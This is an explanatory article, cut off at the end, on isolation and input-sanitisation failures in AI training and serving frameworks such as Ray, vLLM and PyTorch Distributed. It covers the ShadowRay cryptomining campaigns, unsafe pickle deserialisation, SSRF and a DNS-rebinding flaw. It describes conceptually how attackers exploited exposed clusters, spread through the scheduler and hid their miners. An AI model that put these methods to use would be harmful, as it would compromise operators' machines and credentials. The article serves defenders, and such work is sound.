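# Security failures in distributed AI training and serving frameworks: isolation and input sanitisation

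## How shared AI compute works and what its security boundaries are

Distributed AI frameworks spread the training or running of an AI model over many processors. Large models need them because no single processor has room for the whole model. vLLM is a popular open-source program for running language models. The *Architecture Overview* in its documentation gives the example of a model with 405 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights take up about 810 gigabytes, so an operator whose graphics processors (GPUs) have 80 gigabytes of memory each might use 16 of them and put about 50 gigabytes on each. Ray and PyTorch Distributed spread training jobs similarly. Triton, from the chip company NVIDIA, runs trained models, as vLLM does.

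GPUs of this kind are expensive, so operators often let several users, teams or customers share the same machines. Each of these is called a tenant, and no tenant should be able to reach another's work. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how cloud companies run language models, describes a trade-off in which packing tenants more tightly onto the hardware makes them share more memory channels, caches and power circuits, and weakens the separation between them.

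When the separation fails, or when a program acts on data it should have rejected, an attacker may read data such as users' prompts, a company's model weights, or the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that software uses to log in to other services. The attacker may also hijack the machines and use the owner's GPUs for something else. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how attackers published altered copies of Ultralytics, a package of image-recognition models. The copies installed hidden cryptocurrency miners on the machines of people who downloaded them.

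### The path of a training job

Suppose a researcher rents part of a cluster, a group of machines joined by a fast network, to train a model. The researcher sends a script to a submission interface, a web page or network address that accepts jobs. A scheduler then assigns the job to machines with free GPUs. The submission interface and scheduler are part of the control plane, the services that schedule jobs, add machines and change settings. Other services run the jobs themselves. Many operators use Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and supervises programs across a cluster, for much of the control plane.

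On each chosen machine, or host, Kubernetes starts a container, a packaged program that the operating system isolates from others on the same host. The container runs workers, processes that each carry out part of the job, usually one per GPU. Each worker loads software libraries, training data and often a model file with starting weights that someone else has published. In the simplest arrangement, every worker has a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. At each training step, it calculates how the weights should change to fit that share, sends the result to the other workers, and combines their results with its own. A slow message at any step leaves costly GPUs idle.

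### The path of a chat request

The finished weights go to an inference server, software that loads a trained model and answers requests to it. In the design that vLLM's developers describe, a chat request first reaches an API server, a process that accepts requests over the web. The API server splits the text into tokens, the short pieces that a language model reads, and downloads any picture the request links to. It then sends the result through a messaging library called ZeroMQ to another process, the engine core. The engine core has its own scheduler, which chooses the requests to process at each moment, and manages the KV cache, the intermediate results that a language model stores for text it has already processed. The engine core sends the work to the GPU workers, which run the model, and the API server streams the answer back to the user. A machine with four GPUs that jointly run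 one model needs six such processes, while one with eight GPUs running four copies of a model needs seventeen.

Tenants are less separated in serving than in training. One copy of the model can process requests from different customers at the same time, with their KV caches in the same GPU memory. The server may also use prefix caching, which saves work by reusing one request's KV cache for a later request that begins with the same text. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of a company that runs coding assistants on its own GPUs, reports that proprietary code, database layouts and requests from several departments are held together in GPU memory and in the hosts' logs.

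At five points on the two paths, data passes from a less trusted party to a program with more access than that party has.

| From | To | What passes | What the receiver can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Submission interface | Code and job settings | Every machine on which it can start a job |
| Chat user | API server | Text, pictures, web addresses | Internal machines that the user cannot contact |
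| Publisher of a model or library | Worker | Files | The tenant's data and credentials |
| Worker | Another worker or the engine core | Numbers, settings, program objects | Data and GPUs on another machine |
| Container | Host | Calls to the operating system and GPU driver | Other tenants' containers |

Stored files are an easily overlooked security risk because they may look like the program's own. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guidance for operators, warns that the server loads files from its cache directories without checking whether anyone has altered them, and that some of those files are in formats that can run code. A tenant who can write to these directories may be able to take over the server without sending it a request.

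### Three attackers

An outsider on the internet has no account and can reach only what the operator has exposed, on purpose or by mistake. A firewall that blocks everything except the public chat address gives strong protection against this attacker.

A paying tenant is already past the firewall, and the operator cannot simply refuse their input because the service exists to run their jobs, load their models and answer their prompts. Amazon Web Services' *Tenant Isolation* guidance recommends that operators who give tenants direct access to a shared Kubernetes cluster assume that those tenants run untrusted code. The advice fits AI services well, since a tenant can be anyone with a payment card or a real customer's stolen password.

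The remaining attacker controls a compromised worker, for example through a poisoned library or through AI-written code that the worker ran. This attacker can contact internal addresses hidden from outsiders and read whatever the worker holds. In one of its multi-machine modes, vLLM copies nearly all of its main process's environment variables to the workers, and these settings often include access keys for cloud storage or model downloads. The developers argue that withholding the keys would protect little, because anyone who can run code on one machine of a Ray cluster can run it on all of them. However, vLLM copies the keys to the GPU machines even if the operator deliberately kept them off those machines, unless the operator has listed them as exceptions.

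Some organisations plan for a compromised worker from the start. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, describes tests in which AI agents write and run code. The team runs these tests on a cluster that is physically separate from the GPUs used for routine training and has no outgoing network connection or route to internal systems.

### Isolation, authentication, authorisation and input sanitisation

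Defenders have four kinds of protection against these attackers. Isolation keeps one tenant or process from affecting another by placing an isolation boundary between them, such as a separate network, container or virtual machine. Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Input sanitisation checks, restricts or rewrites received data before a program acts on it.

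A vLLM server shared by a bank and a clinic shows why an operator needs all of them. The operator gives each customer an API key, a secret string that the customer's software sends with every request. This is authentication, but vLLM checks the key only at some of the server's addresses, chiefly those for ordinary model requests. Other addresses stay open, including some that let a caller pause the server or replace the model's weights. The operator therefore adds a gateway that requires a key at every address.

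Strangers can no longer get in, but the bank has a valid key and could use it to pause the server in the middle of the clinic's work. The operator needs authorisation rules that reserve such commands for administrators. Those rules still allow someone at the bank to send a chat request with a picture link that points to a machine inside the operator's network. Sanitisation has to catch such links, for instance by checking them against a list of sites from which the server may download. If the code that decodes pictures has a bug that lets a crafted image take over the whole server, only isolation limits the damage. With a separate server for each customer, an attacker at the bank would not find the clinic's prompts in memory.

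Isolation does not make the other protections unnecessary. A server that has no route to any other machine but requires no key will still accept requests from anyone who finds its public address, and the operator pays for the GPU time. The protections also depend on one another. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* calls authorisation the most important kind of isolation for the control plane, because a tenant who can edit other tenants' settings can switch off every other safeguard.

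### Serialisation, and why loading a pickle can run code

A running program keeps its objects in memory as structures that point to one another. To send an object to another machine or save it to a file, the program serialises it, or flattens it into a sequence of bytes. Deserialisation turns received bytes back into objects, and it happens at nearly every crossing in the table above.

Data formats differ in what they can represent. JSON, the text format most web services use, can represent only text, numbers, true and false, an empty value, and lists and labelled groups of these. A program reading JSON only builds these values. The format cannot specify a function to call, so reading it does not run an attacker's code.

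Pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format, can represent almost any Python object, including user-defined types, by storing instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can name a function or class, which the loading program imports and may call with inputs that also come from the pickled bytes. Normally the call does something harmless, such as reassembling a table of numbers. But whoever wrote the bytes chose the function, and they could have chosen one that deletes files or starts other programs. Inspecting the object after loading does not prevent this, because the function has already run.

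Python's *pickle* documentation tells readers never to load data from an untrusted source. It suggests signing the data so that the receiver can detect tampering, or using JSON instead. A signature protects against an outsider who lacks the signing key, but not against a compromised worker that holds the key and signs its own malicious message. The documentation says that reading JSON does not "in itself" create the same vulnerability, but the program could still use the values unsafely.

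Developers still use pickle because it stores complex objects without any extra programming, and several machine-learning file formats came to depend on it, according to a 2024 article on LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. Nguyen and colleagues gathered 312,868 security discussions by developers from the code-sharing sites Hugging Face and GitHub and sorted a sample of 753 posts by hand. Unsafe deserialisation, a risk of using pickle, was among the most frequent problems.

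### Server-side request forgery

Otherwise harmless JSON can also contain a dangerous web address. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses, often one that only the server can reach. Chat services that accept links to pictures are likely targets because they are designed to fetch addresses that users supply. Attackers usually aim for the metadata service, an internal address on a cloud machine that gives software on it settings and temporary credentials. The metadata service answers because the request comes from the machine itself, and if any of the reply reaches the attacker, the attacker may gain the server's access to storage and other services. vLLM's developers advise operators to list the sites from which the server may download media, and to consider turning off redirects, which can send the server from a permitted site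 to a forbidden address.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of files, running processes and network connections, but all containers on a host share the same kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. A bug in the kernel, or in the software that sets up the container, can therefore let a program escape to the host and from there into other containers. Kubernetes' developers consider containers a weaker boundary than virtual machines because of this shared kernel. They also note that giving each tenant its own hosts lowers the risk only somewhat, since a skilled attacker who escapes a container can use the management software on that host to move to other hosts.

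A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. A separate program, the hypervisor, divides the real hardware among the virtual machines with help from the processor, so an attacker who breaks the kernel inside one virtual machine must still get through the hypervisor. This isolation requires extra memory, slows startup and makes more work for the operator. For tenants who run untrusted code, AWS recommends a compromise, either very small virtual machines or a substitute kernel that stands between the container and the real one. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, which advises cloud operators, is stricter about the control plane. It recommends that tenants with direct access to Kubernetes each have their own cluster, with virtual machines as its worker nodes.

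### Why designers assumed a trusted network

Much AI software accepts messages from any machine that can contact it, partly for speed. Workers exchange messages at every training step, and each identity check or round of encryption adds delay. According to vLLM, PyTorch's developers left authorisation out of messages between workers for performance reasons. Convenience matters at least as much. Researchers want to send any object to any free machine and run code they have just written, without first setting up accounts and certificates. Ray's *Security* therefore leaves isolation to whoever runs the network around the framework.

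The assumption is reasonable for one team on a closed network, and probably saves trouble. It stops being reasonable when the operator adds a second tenant or an attacker compromises a worker, and the software does not alert the operator to either change. Kubernetes, the layer underneath, by default lets all containers in a cluster contact one another over unencrypted connections. Operators can forbid this with network policies, but the policies have no effect if the cluster's networking add-on does not support them.

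The company in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* added the missing boundaries itself. It uses strict network policies, encrypted connections, a personal access token for every developer, and an NVIDIA feature that splits one GPU into partitions with their own memory. But the machines that serve the large model are not partitioned. On those machines, requests from different departments share GPU memory with prefix caching switched on, and mostly the access tokens separate them. The tokens control who may send a request, but do not by themselves stop the server from reusing one department's cached text for another. Hardware that encrypts data during processing would give stronger protection, but *LLMs in Cloud* lists slower memory and more awkward sharing among its drawbacks.

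### How to read a CVE, a CVSS score and a KEV listing

Public records of security flaws use three abbreviations, each for a different kind of information. A CVE is a flaw's public identifier, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a number. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that approved organisations, which can include the software's own maker, assign the identifiers. A record may be reserved (it has a number but no details yet), published or rejected. The identifier ensures that everyone is referring to the same flaw, but it doesn't indicate how severe the flaw is.

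CVSS rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 or more is high, and 9.0 or more is critical. The score comes with a vector string, a line of abbreviations that is often more informative than the number. "AV:N" means that an attacker can attack over a network, and "PR:N" means that the attacker needs no account; together they describe the outsider. "PR:L" means that an ordinary account is enough, which describes the tenant. Under CVSS version 3.1, an easy network attack with severe effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability typically scores 9.8 if it needs no account and 8.8 if it needs an ordinary one. That difference means little on a cluster where anyone can buy an account.

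NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The database's own scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how a particular organisation uses the software. If a maker announces a flaw but withholds the details, the database's analysts assume the worst and score it 10.0. NIST (2026), which runs the database, announced that from 15 April 2026 it would analyse only the flaws it considers most important, after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It would also stop routinely adding its own score where the body that issued the CVE had supplied one. The score in a recent record may therefore come from the product's maker, which is a reason to check who assigned it.

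CISA's KEV catalogue lists flaws known to have been exploited. CISA adds a flaw if the flaw has a CVE, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. An attack on a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders, counts as evidence, but scanning for vulnerable machines or a researcher's demonstration does not.

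A listing also affects how fast US federal agencies must act. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that sets deadlines according to whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they gain. When all four factors indicate the highest risk, agencies have three days and must also check whether an intruder is already inside, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. The directive binds only civilian agencies, and repairs elsewhere are slow. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon that show organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, with a median time of 43 days.

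Absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety. Victims may not report an attack, or may never notice that someone else is using their GPUs. If a program's developers consider the dangerous behaviour part of the design, they may not release an update, so the flaw can fail the catalogue's requirement for a clear remedy even if many attackers exploit it.

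## Ray: clusters that run any job they receive

Ray is an open-source framework that runs Python programs across many machines. The company Anyscale develops it, and the PyTorch Foundation has hosted it since October 2025, alongside PyTorch and vLLM. Ray can scale the same workload from one machine to thousands, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025). A Ray cluster runs any code it receives, and until November 2025 Ray had no built-in way to check who sent that code.

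### How a cluster takes in work

A Ray cluster has one head node and usually several worker nodes, each a machine or a container. The head node runs most of the control plane. Programmers divide their work into tasks, which are functions that run once, and actors, which are processes that keep running and store data between calls. A researcher comparing a hundred training settings can submit a hundred tasks, and Ray assigns each one to a free processor.

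Three services connect people to the cluster. The dashboard is a web page for watching machines, jobs and logs. The Jobs interface, which runs alongside the dashboard, accepts jobs that each name a command for the cluster to run. Ray Client links a programmer's laptop to the cluster for interactive work. Ray's *Security* guidance warns that anyone who can contact these services can run any code on the cluster. They can submit the code openly or hide it in the Python objects that Ray exchanges, which it serialises with a relative of pickle.

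In Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*, a researcher named Garcia explains that an attacker who finds an exposed cluster needs only a network route to the right port and some basic Python. The attacker therefore doesn't need to guess a password or corrupt memory.

Ray can run jobs from several teams in one cluster, but it does not isolate them from each other and has no access controls for the developers who share it. Suppose a bank's fraud and marketing teams share a cluster. A marketing job could read card transactions that the fraud team's workers have stored there, or take the credentials those workers use, and Ray would run it like any other job. Ray's developers tell operators to give each team its own isolated cluster if their work must stay separate. They also warn that encrypting traffic between nodes does not replace a closed network.

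### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

Security researchers published five flaws in Ray in November 2023. One of them, CVE-2023-48022, lets a remote attacker run code through the Jobs interface. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale reported fixes for the other four but declined to treat this one as a vulnerability. It argued that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster and that the lack of authentication inside was a design decision, though it planned to add authentication later as an extra layer. VentureBeat's *Anyscale addresses critical vulnerability on Ray framework* quotes the company as calling the behaviour "an expected behavior and a product feature".

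OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in Google's database of open-source flaws, is labelled "disputed" and includes the vendor's position that the report is irrelevant.

Several other organisations have treated the behaviour as a real flaw. Red Hat's *Ray Job Submission Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) lists it as high severity in the software company's tracker. *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024), an entry in the OECD's register of harm from AI systems, classes the attacks as an AI incident despite the dispute, because independent researchers had confirmed the exploitation and the harm. Oligo, the security company that named the flaw ShadowRay, argues that the dispute is dangerous because organisations may keep running exploitable software while they wait for a patch that will never be released.

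The maintainers are right that no patch could stop Ray from running code, because that is its purpose. SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine, also runs any command, but it requires a key or password first, and Ray did not. Anyscale had already added authentication to the clusters it hosts for customers. Saglam (2025) conceded in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, a post on Anyscale's blog, that relying on the network alone was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments".

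Every host and service on the trusted network has to be trustworthy, because each can in effect submit work to the cluster (Saglam, 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*). An intruder who takes over one badly maintained web server on that network also gains access to the GPUs, even if the operator never exposed Ray to the internet.

Oligo's case also has weak points. The company sells software that detects such attacks, so it benefits when people are alarmed about them. Operators normally respond to a CVE by upgrading, but no upgrade removes this behaviour, and a scanner that finds Ray installed on a machine can't distinguish an isolated cluster from an exposed one. Oligo's researchers also accept that the design is safe in a trusted environment not exposed to the internet.

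MITRE, the non-profit organisation that assigned CVE-2023-48022 and oversees part of the CVE programme, does not simply side with Oligo either. Ray 2.52.0 introduced authentication in November 2025 but left it off by default, and the security firm VulnCheck gave that default a separate identifier, CVE-2025-34351. The original entry, in GCVE's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025), describes the same danger as before, that a stranger could submit jobs. VulnCheck withdrew the identifier on 2 December at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives two grounds: the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, and the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. These grounds fit together awkwardly, because if the vendor's model decides what counts as a vulnerability, it is hard to see why the older entry should survive.

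Both sides agree about what the software does, and "insecure default" is probably the fairest name for it. Ray was safe in the setting its developers described, but it did nothing to protect operators who ran it outside that setting, as many did.

### The campaign of 2023–24

Attackers were using exposed clusters before the CVE existed. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, dates the first known campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, with victims in sectors including education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. The attackers opened reverse shells, which are connections from a victim's machine that give the attacker a command line on it. They also downloaded a tool to gain administrator rights, copied scrambled passwords and installed XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner.

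Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild* reports that some machines had been compromised for at least seven months. Many still held a history of the commands their owners had typed, which could reveal what the machine was used for and any password included in a command. VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads* reports that attackers could reach credentials, keys and tokens as well as computing power.

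The scale is much less certain. VentureBeat wrote of thousands of companies, while Oligo originally reported that hundreds were exposed. Censys, a firm that scans the internet, counted only 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March 2024 (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). One host can give access to a large cluster, so 315 hosts could still mean many machines, but the low count makes thousands of victim companies hard to believe.

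Anyscale responded with a script and matching server, described in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, that operators can use to check whether their cluster's ports are open to the internet. The tool checks for the right problem, but the operators who most need it don't know they have anything to check.

### The campaign of 2025

A second group, calling itself IronErn440, exploited the same behaviour on a larger scale. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that their team at Oligo had found the campaign in early November 2025, with signs that it might have begun in September 2024.

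The attackers sent small test jobs to addresses across the internet. Any cluster that ran the job contacted a server the attackers were watching, so they could tell it was open. They then submitted larger jobs. When a job failed, Ray's dashboard displayed detailed error messages, which the attackers used to correct their code. Some of that code had explanatory comments and pointless status messages of the kind language models tend to add, and the researchers concluded that the attackers had used a language model to write it.

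The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to reach the rest of a cluster. A malicious job retrieved a list of working nodes from Ray, then scheduled a copy of the malware on each one. The attackers didn't need a stolen password or another flaw to move between machines, as they would in an ordinary office network, because a scheduler is designed to place code on chosen machines. Firewalls between the nodes would not have helped much, since Ray needs those connections for legitimate work.

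The group then tried to stay unnoticed. One program measured a cluster's processors and GPUs and requested about 60% of them, so that the owner's jobs would slow down but keep running. The attackers gave their miners the names of routine system processes and sent the mining traffic over an encrypted connection that resembled normal web browsing. On one cluster the miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed GPU use at 0%, so defenders also need readings from the GPU driver or the cloud provider. However, several compromised clusters ran at 99% of processor capacity, and the attackers killed rival groups' miners and sometimes the owners' jobs.

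The attackers mainly gained computing power. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also took passwords for a company's production database from the settings of its Ray jobs, and they could have taken cloud credentials from other machines. One server had access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the attackers could have copied this material, but not that they did. The group also used some clusters to flood websites with traffic and others to search for new victims, so the infection partly spread itself.

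Taking the attackers' files offline barely slowed them. Compromised machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from an account on GitLab, a code-sharing site. GitLab closed the account on 5 November, and by 10 November the group had moved to GitHub. GitHub closed that account on 17 November, and a new one appeared within two hours. The clusters were still open, so the group only needed somewhere else to keep its files.

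### CVE-2025-62593: a web page that reaches a laptop

Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, where the dashboard normally listens only on localhost, the address a machine uses to contact itself, so other machines cannot connect to it directly. But a browser on the laptop can connect, and it runs code from the websites the user visits. Ray's developers knew this and tried to make Ray refuse jobs sent by browsers.

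Ray's check relied on the User-Agent header, a line in each web request that names the program sending it. Browsers traditionally begin this line with "Mozilla", so Ray refused job submissions whose User-Agent began that way. But the web standard for requests made by scripts lets a script set its own User-Agent. Saglam explains in the 2026 post that Firefox and Safari follow the standard on this point and Chrome does not. A malicious page in Firefox could therefore send a different User-Agent and pass the check.

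Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which restricts how a page from one site can interact with another site. The attack gets around this with DNS rebinding. DNS translates a site's name into a numerical address. The attacker first points the name of a site they own to their own server, which delivers the page, and then points it to the developer's machine. Because the browser compares names rather than numerical addresses, it treats the local Ray dashboard as part of the attacker's site and lets the page send it a job. The developer only has to open the page or see a malicious advertisement. The same attack can reach Ray on other machines in the developer's network, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*.

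MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025), the official CVE record, gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.4. A developer who followed the advice about closed networks could still be vulnerable, because the browser was already inside the network. Ray also used a check on a value that the sender controls as a substitute for authentication.

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, fixed the vulnerability. Saglam writes that it replaced the old test with proper controls on where a browser request comes from. But the code that Corgea, a security company, reproduces seems to keep the old check for "Mozilla" and add a second, which refuses requests with any of several headers that browsers attach to describe a request's origin. Saglam recommends a later release where possible, because the developers have strengthened the browser checks again since 2.52.0.

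CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 17 August 2026 and gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to fix it. However, the best-documented attempt to exploit it would probably have failed. Corgea reports an analysis by the security firm Bitsight of RondoDox, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control) whose operators were trying to exploit the flaw even before the CVE appeared. The sample that Bitsight examined sent a User-Agent beginning with "Mozilla", which even the original check would have refused. CISA may have better evidence. The sample still shows that criminals were interested in the flaw, and only a small change would have corrected their request.

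### How token authentication works

Ray 2.52.0 also introduced the authentication that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. It uses a token, a secret string that works like a password for the whole cluster. The operator generates the token and copies it to every node and to every machine from which people submit jobs. Each service loads the token when the cluster starts, then checks each request it receives for a matching token. If the token is missing or incorrect, Ray returns an error and does not run the job.

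Dashboard users paste in the token once, and the browser keeps it for up to 30 days in a cookie that scripts on a page cannot read. The token also stops the DNS rebinding attack, because the malicious page may still reach the dashboard but cannot read or guess the token.

The protection has some gaps. Certain messages between processes on the same node need no token, because those processes are assumed to trust one another already. Ray's programmers also have to connect each new web service to the token check by hand, according to Ray's design document *Token Authentication*. If a programmer forgets, the service could accept requests without a token while the cluster's operator believes it is protected.

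Ray's developers are switching the protection on in stages. Operators of 2.52.0 had to switch it on themselves, although the 2025 announcement described it as "opt-out".

| Ray release | What happens if the operator changes no settings |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | Ray has no built-in authentication |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Authentication is available but off |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | It is on for a local cluster that a Python program starts for itself. A head node started from the command line uses a token if it finds one; otherwise it starts unprotected and logs a warning |
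| From 2.61 | It is on for every cluster, and a head node will not start without a token |

The newest release in late November 2026 was 2.60.1, according to PyPI, the main Python package index, so the rule for all clusters had not yet taken effect. This is easy to miss because the development version of Ray's token guide already describes the behaviour of 2.61 in the present tense. An operator who reads it and then installs 2.60.1 can still start an open head node, with only a log line as a warning.

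The new default will probably protect far more clusters than another warning in the documentation would. It will also interrupt some people's work, because nodes and programs without the right token will fail to connect. Operators can avoid this by disabling authentication with a single setting on every machine, and some in a hurry will presumably do so.

### What one shared token cannot do

The token only blocks people who don't have it. It would have stopped most of what the two ShadowRay groups did, since they were strangers who just sent jobs. It does much less against the other two attackers, the paying tenant and the compromised worker.

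The bank's two teams must use the same token to submit jobs, so Ray cannot tell from it which team sent a request. Requiring a token also does not improve Ray's isolation of jobs once they start. To shut out one employee, the operator must change the token for everybody and restart the cluster, because a cluster keeps its token for as long as it runs. By default, Ray stores the token as plain text in a file and sends it unencrypted, according to Ray's current token guide. The token never expires, so someone who copied it a year ago can still use it if the operator has not replaced it since.

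A token also doesn't protect against harmful data in a legitimate job. OSV's *CVE-2026-57516* describes a flaw in how Ray reads archives in WebDataset, a format for training data. Before version 2.56.0, Ray loaded pickle files in these archives without restriction, so a malicious dataset could run code on every worker that processed it. The researcher who started the job would have had a valid token, so preventing the attack required input sanitisation.

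Ray's developers recommend separate clusters for tenants who need isolation. Each cluster can then have its own token. KubeRay, the tool that runs Ray on Kubernetes, can generate a random token and store it as a Kubernetes secret, as Ray's KubeRay guide describes. A job in one tenant's cluster cannot use Ray's scheduler to reach another tenant's cluster. However, idle GPUs in one cluster are not automatically available to the others, and weaknesses in the underlying containers or network policies could still undermine the isolation.

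From version 2.55, Ray can instead use Kubernetes to control who can access a cluster. Each person presents their own Kubernetes credential, and Kubernetes checks whether they have permission to use that cluster. An administrator can remove one person's permission without affecting the others. According to Ray's Kubernetes access guide, the change may take up to five minutes because Ray caches recent approvals for that long. This authorisation covers only access to the cluster, so anyone with permission can run any code there, including code that reads a colleague's work.

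| | One shared token | Separate clusters, each with a token | Kubernetes access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit jobs | Anyone with the token | Anyone with that cluster's token | People with permission for that cluster |
| How to remove one person | Replace everyone's token and restart | Replace that cluster's token and restart | Delete the person's permission |
| What separates two tenants' jobs | Nothing | The network and container or machine boundaries between clusters | Nothing, if they share a cluster |

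The last two combine well. A bank could give each team its own cluster, use Kubernetes permissions to control who can access it, and put the most sensitive cluster on its own machines.

### Do operators supply the network boundary?

The maintainers' position in the dispute depends on operators putting Ray behind a closed network. Lumelsky and Elbaz found evidence that many do not. They used the search engine Shodan to count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, though their report also gives the figure as "over 200,000". They confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, but some secondary reports describe the full count as compromised machines.

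The true number of carelessly exposed clusters could be far below 230,000, though it was clearly large enough to sustain a long campaign. Censys had found 315 affected hosts about 20 months earlier. Ray did spread in that time, but growth of several hundredfold is hard to believe, and the firms probably used different signs to recognise a Ray server.

Wider measurements suggest the problem is not limited to Ray. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched for 15 kinds of AI software with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. They identified services by signs such as page titles and usual port numbers, and checked some of the results by hand. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 publicly reachable services. Nearly half ran Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, and 6,077 ran vLLM. The team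 then sampled each kind and sent requests without credentials to 158 known addresses where such software accepts commands. They found widespread unauthenticated access, including to sensitive operations.

Only 365 of the services were Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests to trained models. The study did not search for the dashboard or the Jobs interface, so this figure is weak evidence about ShadowRay. The study also cannot show what share of all operators make this mistake, because a search of the public internet misses clusters behind a firewall. Some of the software it counted, such as tools for sharing demonstrations, is often public on purpose. Still, the study shows that a framework whose safety depends on every operator closing the network will leave a great many machines open.

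Safer defaults help, but people undo them when they get in the way. Ollama listens only on localhost by default, according to *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), but Ollama's instructions for serving several users include opening it to the network. Hammouchi and Lenzini see this as a predictable result of software that assumes a trusted network and leaves the operator to build one. Ray has a similar setting for its dashboard, and Saglam advises operators to check for it in configuration files and ready-made container images, where someone else may have switched it on.

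Hammouchi and Lenzini also tested how quickly strangers find an open machine. Their honeypot, InferD, imitates AI services such as Ollama, vLLM and several commercial chat interfaces. It answers every request with prepared replies and never runs anything it receives. The operating system blocks it from opening connections to other machines, so an attacker cannot use it against anyone else. The researchers ran it on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026 without advertising it.

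The first probes arrived within hours, and the honeypot eventually recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most of this was reconnaissance. Many of the addresses belonged to known scanning services, and 71% sent only one request. But three addresses sent 601 requests, about 2.5% of the total, carrying a program built to steal credentials. The program would have searched the machine for about 80 named settings where operators keep passwords and keys, then requested more credentials from the cloud's metadata service. It would have returned what it found in an ordinary-looking reply, so a defender watching only for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed the theft. A second version that searched more places appeared three days later.

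InferD does not imitate Ray and draws no conclusions about the whole internet from its single server, but the speed of discovery still matters to Ray operators. If an operator opens a dashboard for an afternoon to show it to a colleague, a stranger may find it before the operator closes it.

Some platforms now add their own security controls to Ray clusters. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes how OpenShift AI 3.0, the company's Kubernetes-based platform, applies network isolation, authentication and access controls by default, so researchers get an isolated network even if they have not read Ray's security guidance.

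## PyTorch Distributed and ZeroMQ: messages between workers that run as code

Ray's token controls who may submit a job. Once the job starts, its workers open connections to one another. Many of these connections use PyTorch Distributed, the part of the PyTorch machine-learning library that links processes on different machines, or ZeroMQ, the messaging library in vLLM. By default, neither verifies the sender, and often no other program does either. Several AI programs unpickled whatever arrived, so a message could run code on the machine that received it.

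### What workers send one another

Most of the traffic is tensors, which are grids of numbers. In training they hold proposed changes to the weights, and in multi-machine inference they hold intermediate results that the next GPU needs. Workers usually exchange them through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs. The number of values and their layout are fixed in advance, so the receiver only has to copy them into memory.

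Control messages, which are much smaller, tell a worker which requests to process next or describe a tensor that is about to arrive. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), a record of a flaw in vLLM, explains that vLLM sent the tensors through PyTorch Distributed and only their descriptions through ZeroMQ. Processes on the same machine can read control messages from shared memory. For other machines, vLLM's message queue publishes them on a ZeroMQ socket, an endpoint that a program opens for network messages.

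Workers first have to find each other. PyTorch provides the TCPStore for this, a small key-value store that one process runs and the others connect to. Each worker starts with the store's address and port, its own number and the total number of workers. The workers then use the store to exchange the details they need to set up faster connections. vLLM also has functions that pass whole Python objects between workers through the store.

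Pickle suits control messages because their contents vary. If developers add a settings object to a message that used to hold only a list of requests, pickle handles it without new code. With a plain data format, they have to decide how to represent each kind of object and write code to convert it. ZeroMQ's Python library, pyzmq, has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives and unpickles a message in one step. Orca Security, a cloud security company, calls pickle "the path of least resistance" for projects where model performance matters more than security. However, the sender of a pickled message can choose functions for the receiver to run.

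### PyTorch's position

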